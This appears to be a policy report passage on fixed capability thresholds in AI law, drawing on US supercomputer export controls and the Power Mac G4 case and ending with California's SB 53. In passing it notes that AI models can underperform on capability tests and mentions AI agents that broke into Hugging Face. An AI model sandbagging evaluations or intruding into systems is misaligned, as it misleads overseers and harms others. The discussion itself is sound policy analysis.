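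The earliest supercomputer controls, which the United States and Japan agreed on in 1984, restricted exports of about ten of the fastest computers, listed by name. Such a list can be updated as faster computers appear, much as a relative threshold adjusts, but the governments didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two countries adopted a fixed line at 195 MTOPS. That year, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested an index instead. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was making workstations above the line, and when President Clinton visited the company, an employee asked him to raise it. The line rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994.

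In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Most of the later disputes concerned tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. According to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1998), civilian buyers in these countries could receive a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while the limit for military buyers and weapons programs was 2,000 MTOPS.

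The table covers tier 3 from that point on. The notice line is the speed above which an exporter had to notify the government before a sale.

| Decision | License line for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Notice line (MTOPS) | Notice line in force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 rules and 1998 act | 7,000 | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
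| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The Commerce Department issued the rules. Its Bureau of Export Administration published the 12,300 figure in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and the 28,000 figure in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. From June 1991 to March 2002, the threshold doubled about every 13 months on average.

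In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. Experts had been asking for a new measure for years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports their complaint that MTOPS depended too heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

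### The Power Macintosh G4

Congress added the notice requirement in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, after exporters had sent computers to military sites in China and illegally sent 17 machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Anyone planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, which passed the notice to other agencies. If none objected within ten days, the exporter could ship the computer without a license.

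Apple began selling the Power Macintosh G4 in the autumn of 1999. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing that October, published as *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), CCRE's co-chairman Dan Hoydysh said that the G4, at about 2,700 MTOPS, was the first single-processor personal computer above the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, which was meant for supercomputers.

Apple advertised the fact with a commercial in which tanks surrounded the computer. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* quotes Steve Jobs, who ran the company, as saying that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still repeated the story that the government had classified the machine as a weapon and that the Pentagon had banned its sale in 50 countries.

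Both claims are exaggerated. The Commerce Department controlled computers under its rules for dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, and the government licensed weapons separately. The G4 was also far below the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3, which had risen to 12,300 that August. Apple could sell to these buyers after giving notice and waiting ten days, unless an agency objected. Only military and weapons-related buyers in tier 3 needed a license from the start. A few countries in tier 4, such as Iran and Iraq, were closed to high-performance computers anyway.

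The notice rule could still work much like a ban for a company like Apple, which sold computers by the thousand through shops. An exporter had to name the final user, and Hoydysh testified that companies selling through chains of distributors often couldn't. Some lost sales, and others removed features to keep their machines below the threshold. According to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple couldn't market the G4 in more than 50 countries until the rules changed in January 2000.

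The same rule had worked well while few machines exceeded the threshold. Exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales to civilian buyers between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 go ahead and required license applications for 101, of which they approved only 16. Gary Milhollin, who directed a research group on nuclear arms control, told the committee that the process had stopped sales to an Indian company running plutonium-producing reactors and a Chinese institute that made missile parts. He saw almost no burden on industry, since exporters filed three or four notices a day.

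That would have changed as ordinary machines crossed 2,000. Hoydysh cited a forecast that manufacturers would sell about five million small servers of the relevant class in 2000. If just 1% had gone to tier 3 countries in separate sales, the department would have received 50,000 notices a year, or about 200 each working day. It was then handling about 40 cases of all kinds a day.

### Six months for each revision

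The 1998 act also slowed changes to the notice line. Before raising it, the President had to report to Congress on how far other countries could supply such computers, every military use buyers could make of them, and how those uses would affect national security. The new line could take effect only 180 days after the report. Clinton sent a report on 27 July 1999, so the G4 remained subject to notice until 23 January 2000. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, most of the other changes announced that July took effect immediately.

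The next revision was out of date before it took effect. In February 2000 the administration proposed a notice line of 12,500, which couldn't take effect until August. CCRE pointed out that ordinary four-chip servers due in the second half of the year would run at nearly twice that speed. The government raised the line again that August, but the new line couldn't take effect until February 2001.

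Hoydysh told the House committee that the six-month wait was longer than many products stayed on the market. He asked for 30 days, the time Congress took to review sales of military hardware. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) records a debate over a bill to shorten the wait. By 2002 the wait had fallen to about 60 days. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) put the 190,000 threshold into effect on 3 March, after an announcement on 2 January.

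The first version of the FRONTIER Act would also delay any change to its thresholds by at least 180 days. The computer threshold doubled every 13 months, which is growth of about 40% in six months. AI time horizons double every 4.3 months, so they grow 2.6-fold in the same period. A delay that was awkward for computers could therefore make a revised time-horizon threshold obsolete by the time it took effect.

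The wait did not produce careful decisions. GAO found that the August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at speeds up to the new threshold, and did not assess how any of those 22 would affect national security. The report behind the January 2002 increase predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO asked the companies that spring, only one was making such a server.

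So the government raised the threshold too late for the G4 and too early for these servers. A long wait makes the second mistake more likely, because an official who wants the threshold to fit the market in six months has to rely on a forecast. A GAO witness told the Senate committee that the executive branch had set the levels by expected rather than actual sales, and much of its information came from the companies that wanted a higher threshold.

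The reporting duty outlasted MTOPS. As late as June 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the President had to report to Congress under the 1998 act to raise the computer threshold.

### When a line is workable

Goodman and colleagues had proposed a way to choose the speed threshold. A workable threshold has to be above the speed of machines that are too common to control, because a rule restricting their sale will fail and lose credibility. It also has to be below the speed needed for dangerous uses, or the machines it was meant to cover will be exempt. If the common machines are already fast enough for every dangerous use, no workable threshold exists.

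They judged how controllable a computer was by its speed, size, price, ease of upgrading, number sold and sales channels. To find out how much computing power dangerous uses needed, they asked people who did such work for the American government to name the least powerful computer that would be enough.

| Date | Too common to control (MTOPS) | Next group of military uses starts at | Room for a line |
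|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | Up to 4,000–5,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997, forecast | Up to about 7,500 | 10,000 | 7,500 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000, forecast | Above 16,000 | None identified | Only if new uses appear |

The range in which a speed threshold can work narrows from both ends. The bottom rises as common machines get faster, and the top falls as programmers improve the software so that any particular use needs less speed. Better training methods similarly reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. New and more demanding uses can widen the range again by raising the top. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

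The test is clear, but its lower limit is hard to establish. GAO objected that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence that machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's estimates of how many units make a product hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that tier 3 countries couldn't readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. By the time of the G4, the disagreement had narrowed. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official who wanted strict controls on supercomputers, told the House committee that trying to control desktop machines was pointless.

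In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. Few uses remained that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

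By 2002 the government had largely stopped basing the threshold on military need. Defense officials told GAO that the market, and what the administration thought it could control, had determined the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's needs. An Energy Department report had concluded a year earlier that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers, and the new threshold allowed machines 19 times as fast. Raising the threshold kept ordinary products out of the rules, but it also removed the controls from computers fast enough for most of the dangerous uses.

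The same test applies to an AI law meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. Here, open-weight models are the equivalent of computers too common to control. Suppose an ability requires a 24-hour time horizon, and the best open-weight model has reached eight hours. If open-weight horizons double every 4.3 months, they will reach 24 hours in less than seven months, and after that no threshold can contain the ability. The test matters less for a duty such as publishing a safety plan, which a developer can carry out however common the ability has become.

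### Linking machines below the line

The controls also failed to cover some powerful systems, because users could connect many uncontrolled computers and have them share a calculation. GAO reports that, by May 1999, people had used readily available parts to build such clusters, rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. That was ten times the license line for civilian buyers in tier 3 at the time, and two and a half times the line set in August 2000. One cluster was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

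Raising the threshold to 70,000 would not have helped, because users could add more machines. The rules rated each computer separately, and the parts were mostly free of controls. GAO considered the whole system ineffective for this reason.

Officials disagreed about how much a cluster could do. The State Department argued that clustering had made effective control impossible, while an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said clusters were harder to run than to build, since without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule the jobs and move the data by hand. Bryen added that the processors in a true supercomputer could access the whole memory at once, which the most complex calculations required. Clusters therefore worked better as substitutes on problems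 that users could divide into nearly independent parts. Groups of AI agents raise the same difficulty for a law based on testing models one at a time.

A buyer could also import a computer below the speed threshold and add processors later, although GAO found no evidence that any country of concern had done so. One proposal was to rate every computer at the highest speed it could reach after upgrading. An AI model is harder to rate this way because nobody knows in advance what tools people will invent to improve it, whereas a computer has a fixed number of processor slots.

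### A formula for speed, a test for time horizon

Apple's engineers could calculate the G4's MTOPS rating from its design, and a regulator using the same formula would have got the same answer. A regulator can find an AI model's time horizon only by testing the model, and the result has a wide margin of error. A manufacturer could get a lower MTOPS rating only by selling a slower computer, whereas an AI model can score below its actual ability on a test.

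In both respects MTOPS resembles training compute. But MTOPS measured what a finished product could do, and ordinary products rose past the fixed limit. A time-horizon threshold would probably drift in the same way, without the certainty that made MTOPS easy to apply.

Computers were also easier to contain than AI models, because somebody had to build and ship each one. Even so, by November 1998 the Commerce Department had checked the location of only 104 of the 390 high-performance computers that exporters sent to tier 3 countries that fiscal year, and most of the unchecked ones were in China. An export rule can slow the spread of computers, but it can do little about an open-weight model that is already on the internet.

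The G4's worst problem came from a rule that required a separate notice for each buyer in a tier 3 country. An ordinary AI product above a fixed threshold would face the same problem only if the law imposed a duty for each customer or use.

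## When wide coverage is a mistake

The notice rule that covered the Power Macintosh G4 looks mistaken because the G4 was an ordinary computer. But an AI product can be both ordinary and dangerous if thousands of customers use it for office work and a few could use it to plan an attack. The number of products above a fixed threshold therefore doesn't show whether the threshold covers too many.

### What the line is for

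*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that matches the law's aim. An AI capability threshold has three likely aims.

If a threshold marks a dangerous ability, it should cover every system with that ability, however common those systems are. American law similarly limits lead to 100 parts per million in any part of a children's product that a child can reach.

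The threshold may instead mark the frontier, where nobody yet knows what the systems can do. Toner calls this a "frontier target", as opposed to a "fixed-capability target", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

A threshold may instead limit a burden to companies that can bear it. Federal workplace rules excuse most businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, even though injuries at those businesses are just as harmful.

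Suppose a law covers every system with a time horizon above eight hours, and three years later it covers 100 systems. All of them have some dangerous ability, four are at the frontier, and 40 come from companies that can easily afford to comply.

| Purpose of the line | Systems it should cover | Systems it covers by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the dangerous ability | 100 | 0 |
| Mark the frontier | 4 | 96 |
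| Confine the burden to companies that can bear it | 40 | 60 |

Limiting the burden on companies can't be a law's only purpose, since nobody would regulate a company just because it could afford to comply. The law must have another aim, and limiting the burden can conflict with it. *The California Report* warns that small companies can build influential and risky models, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A law that exempted small companies would not cover their 60 dangerous systems.

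### Whether a fixed ability stays dangerous

The zero in the table is based on the assumption that the ability is as dangerous after three years as it was when the law passed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that. Societies usually adapt to new technology. For instance, British roads became safer for pedestrians partly through speed limits and safety campaigns.

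One example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to its files. The company can make it harder to find out whom to email, train staff to recognize such emails, and limit how many people can open sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful. None of these measures changes the AI model, so a capability test would give the same result before and after.

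The expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. With invented figures for one kind of attack:

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is new | 10 | 20% | $100 million | $200 million |
| It has spread, and nobody has adapted | 1,000 | 20% | $100 million | $20 billion |
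| It has spread, with weak adaptation | 500 | 10% | $80 million | $4 billion |
| It has spread, with strong adaptation | 500 | 1% | $20 million | $100 million |

If adaptation is strong, the total danger is half what it was when the law passed, and the legislature could reasonably reduce the law's duties. If adaptation is weak, the danger is 20 times what it was, even though every measure helped.

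Bernardi and colleagues also argue that rules fixed at an absolute level of capability would apply to smaller and smaller developers over time, and perhaps one day to individual citizens. They call this "impractical and undesirable", and expect rules based on relative performance to remain more feasible. By an estimate they cite, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 within about four years of its release. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on an absolute threshold alone, but systems above the threshold could still be dangerous even if they are too widespread to regulate.

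Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why defenders might keep up with attackers. As training gets cheaper, small developers gain abilities that only the largest had before, but the largest developers can use the same savings to build more capable models. They could use these models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them.

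That advantage is smaller where attack is easier than defense. In biology, even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. The leaders also lose their advantage when further improvement stops being useful, because everyone else can then catch up. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, or restricting the spread of the ability itself.

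Toner calls the diffusion lag an "adaptation buffer", which governments could use to stockpile protective equipment, develop a universal flu vaccine or help power companies improve their security. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Open-weight models lag by roughly four to eight months, according to the measurements described earlier. Governments could buy masks in that time, but they probably couldn't develop a vaccine.

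### What happened as hacking ability spread

Software security is the best test so far. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared a decade of public records with the published evidence on AI systems that find software flaws. On 12 security benchmarks, open-weight models matched closed models' scores about eight months later. Defenders often need almost that long, because a security fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in a large organization.

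GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks on browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%.

The number of publicly disclosed security flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. But attackers did not get noticeably faster. For flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to listing has been between two and five days every year since 2022. Software vendors did not get noticeably slower. In one large disclosure program, their median time to release a fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

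These records give some support to the adaptation argument, because wider access has not yet produced the faster attacks that many people expected. But they measure only the speed of attacks, not their number. They also cover very little time after October 2026, when the best open-weight models first matched expert accuracy at finding and proving flaws in real software. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, so many known weaknesses remain.

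Restricting access can also slow defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute when a developer withholds a model. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers find one after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have an equivalent. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have helped a larger share of the defenders than of the sophisticated attackers. It would also have helped nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and each of the four release policies compared comes out best under some assumptions.

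The danger from a fixed level of ability can grow even if no new attackers gain access to it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that economic and strategic benefits will lead people to use AI in more high-stakes settings and give it broader permissions. A model that can do little harm drafting emails can do much more once a utility lets it operate equipment. Toner says the adaptation argument doesn't extend to the risk of losing control of AI, because people have much less experience with such problems.

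A legislature can't assume that a dangerous ability will become safe within a certain number of years. It should lighten the duties attached to a threshold for such an ability when there is evidence that defenses have improved, which will probably happen at different times for hacking and for biology.

### Mistakes present from the first day

A time-horizon threshold would also misclassify some systems on the day it took effect, because the length of the software tasks a model can complete is an imperfect sign of danger. These errors wouldn't be drift, because nothing would have changed.

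How long a model can keep track of its work is a fairly good sign of its hacking ability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked on such attacks over days to weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. A model that lost track of its work after ten minutes couldn't do that.

A time-horizon threshold works much worse for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and DeepSeek R1-0528 did about as well. Both open-weight models had time horizons between 30 minutes and an hour, so a one-hour threshold would have covered OpenAI's o3 but neither of them.

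Specialized systems such as MegaSyn have no time horizon. Pilz and colleagues worry that tools that predict how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone develop a biological weapon, and might take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

It would also be a mistake to cover a capable coding agent that a company uses only to update its own accounting software. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill's cost and compute thresholds left out smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered, while applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

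Changing the threshold wouldn't fix these mistakes. Raising it enough to exempt the accounting agent would also exempt equally capable hacking agents, and lowering it to 30 minutes would cover many coding products along with the two open-weight models. A law meant to identify a danger needs a test for that danger. A time horizon is better at showing which general models are near the frontier, but a fixed threshold soon covers too many models for that purpose.

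### How the duty changes the cost of a mistake

Whether a mistake matters depends on what the law requires covered companies to do. Suppose that covering a harmless system costs c, that covering a dangerous one prevents damage worth h, net of costs, and that p is the chance that a system above the threshold is dangerous. Coverage is worthwhile if p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently if p > c / (c + h).

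With invented costs for four kinds of duty:

| Duty | Cost if the system is harmless | Damage prevented if it is dangerous | Share that must be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| Pay for a yearly audit | $1 million | $40 million | 2.4% |
| Get a license before release | $20 million | $100 million | 17% |
| Ban | $400 million | $200 million | 67% |

If five of the hundred systems above a threshold are dangerous, it makes sense to require reports and audits from all hundred, but not to license or ban them all. A ban would cost $38 billion in lost products to prevent $1 billion in damage. But if each dangerous system would cause $20 billion in damage, a ban would be worthwhile even if only two of the hundred were dangerous. So people who disagree about a ban may agree on how many systems are harmless and disagree only about how much damage a dangerous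 one would cause.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues along similar lines that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

Some of the duties before Congress are near the bottom of the table. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER bills would all let the government block dangerous models. A power to block does less harm when a threshold drifts, because the government would use it only against models it considered dangerous, while a licensing rule makes every covered company wait for approval. LawAI recommends combining thresholds with exemptions and different requirements for different tiers, which would spare most ordinary products the heaviest duties.

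Even a reporting duty can cover too many companies, since somebody has to read the reports. *The California Report* notes that overly broad criteria for incident reports have sometimes made the important ones hard to find. Reason Foundation has a similar worry about SB 53, which by default requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, even if nothing has changed. If an official needs two days for each summary, filings from four companies take 32 working days a year, and filings from a hundred take 800, which is full-time work for more than three people.

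### Limiting AI to supervised tools

Some proposals would allow AI only as a tool under human control. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), for example, supports powerful AI tools but would prevent systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A legislature might try to write such a rule by banning any system with a time horizon above eight hours.

A time-horizon threshold would be a poor test of supervision, because a time horizon doesn't measure whether anyone checks a model's work. A programmer can approve every change that a model with a 12-hour horizon suggests. A hospital could let a model with a 20-minute horizon adjust patients' medication with nobody checking its decisions. A ban with a threshold between those two horizons would cover the supervised model and miss the unsupervised one.

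Bernardi and colleagues instead discuss rules about how people use AI. A law could require a human to make certain high-stakes decisions, as a 2023 Senate bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. It could also limit automation in some industries until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials for new drugs. These rules apply to a decision whichever model is used, so they don't cover more products merely because models improve.

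Supervision can fail because people tend to defer to automated advice, and because an AI system's work may become too complicated for a person to check. Pilz and colleagues write that cyberdefense may also require systems that act immediately without human approval, although they acknowledge that this creates new risks. A strict supervision rule could therefore hold back some of the defenses that adaptation depends on, while attackers ignored the rule.

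The strongest argument for a ban based on capability is that some systems may be impossible to control, however carefully people supervise them. If that is true of every system above some capability level, the ban should cover them all. A hundred products above that level would then be evidence that enforcement had failed, not that the ban was too broad. But the legislature would need good reason to think that the danger starts at that level, and a time horizon measured on software tasks isn't enough by itself.

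### SB 53 and the models behind the frontier

With SB 53, California's Legislature wanted to alert people to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the copy of the enacted law in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*California SB 53*, 2025). The Legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, but it left that problem to a future law. By the standards of SB 53, covering a hundred ordinary models would be a mistake, even if some of them were dangerous.

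The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model. So if a frontier model can give expert help with a biological weapon, that can still count as a catastrophic risk even after many other models can do the same.

The argument for a narrow law is that there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous AI behavior. Reason Foundation argues that the state should first collect information through disclosure and incident reports, then base stricter rules on risks that have appeared. This is sensible for burdensome duties but less convincing for light ones. For example, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold that releases a new frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions,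 and can include them in a document it already publishes.

Wider coverage is normally easier to justify when duties cost less to meet, but California legislators reduced both the duties and the coverage. According to the California State Assembly, changes to address opposition included dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

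That exclusion makes it harder to act on the finding about models behind the frontier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as meant to produce evidence for future policy, and says that some risks have gone from hypothetical to documented since the law passed. But a law that requires reports only about frontier models will produce little evidence on whether other models have become dangerous. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other models, and it doesn't cover companies that have never trained a frontier model.

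ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also criticizes the law for lacking a way to update itself, since the yearly review is only advisory.

Requiring incident reports about models behind the frontier would be a limited way to fill the gap. *The California Report* points out that such a duty burdens a company only when an incident happens. Small companies would have no yearly paperwork, and the Legislature would have some evidence to help it decide when its finding had come true.
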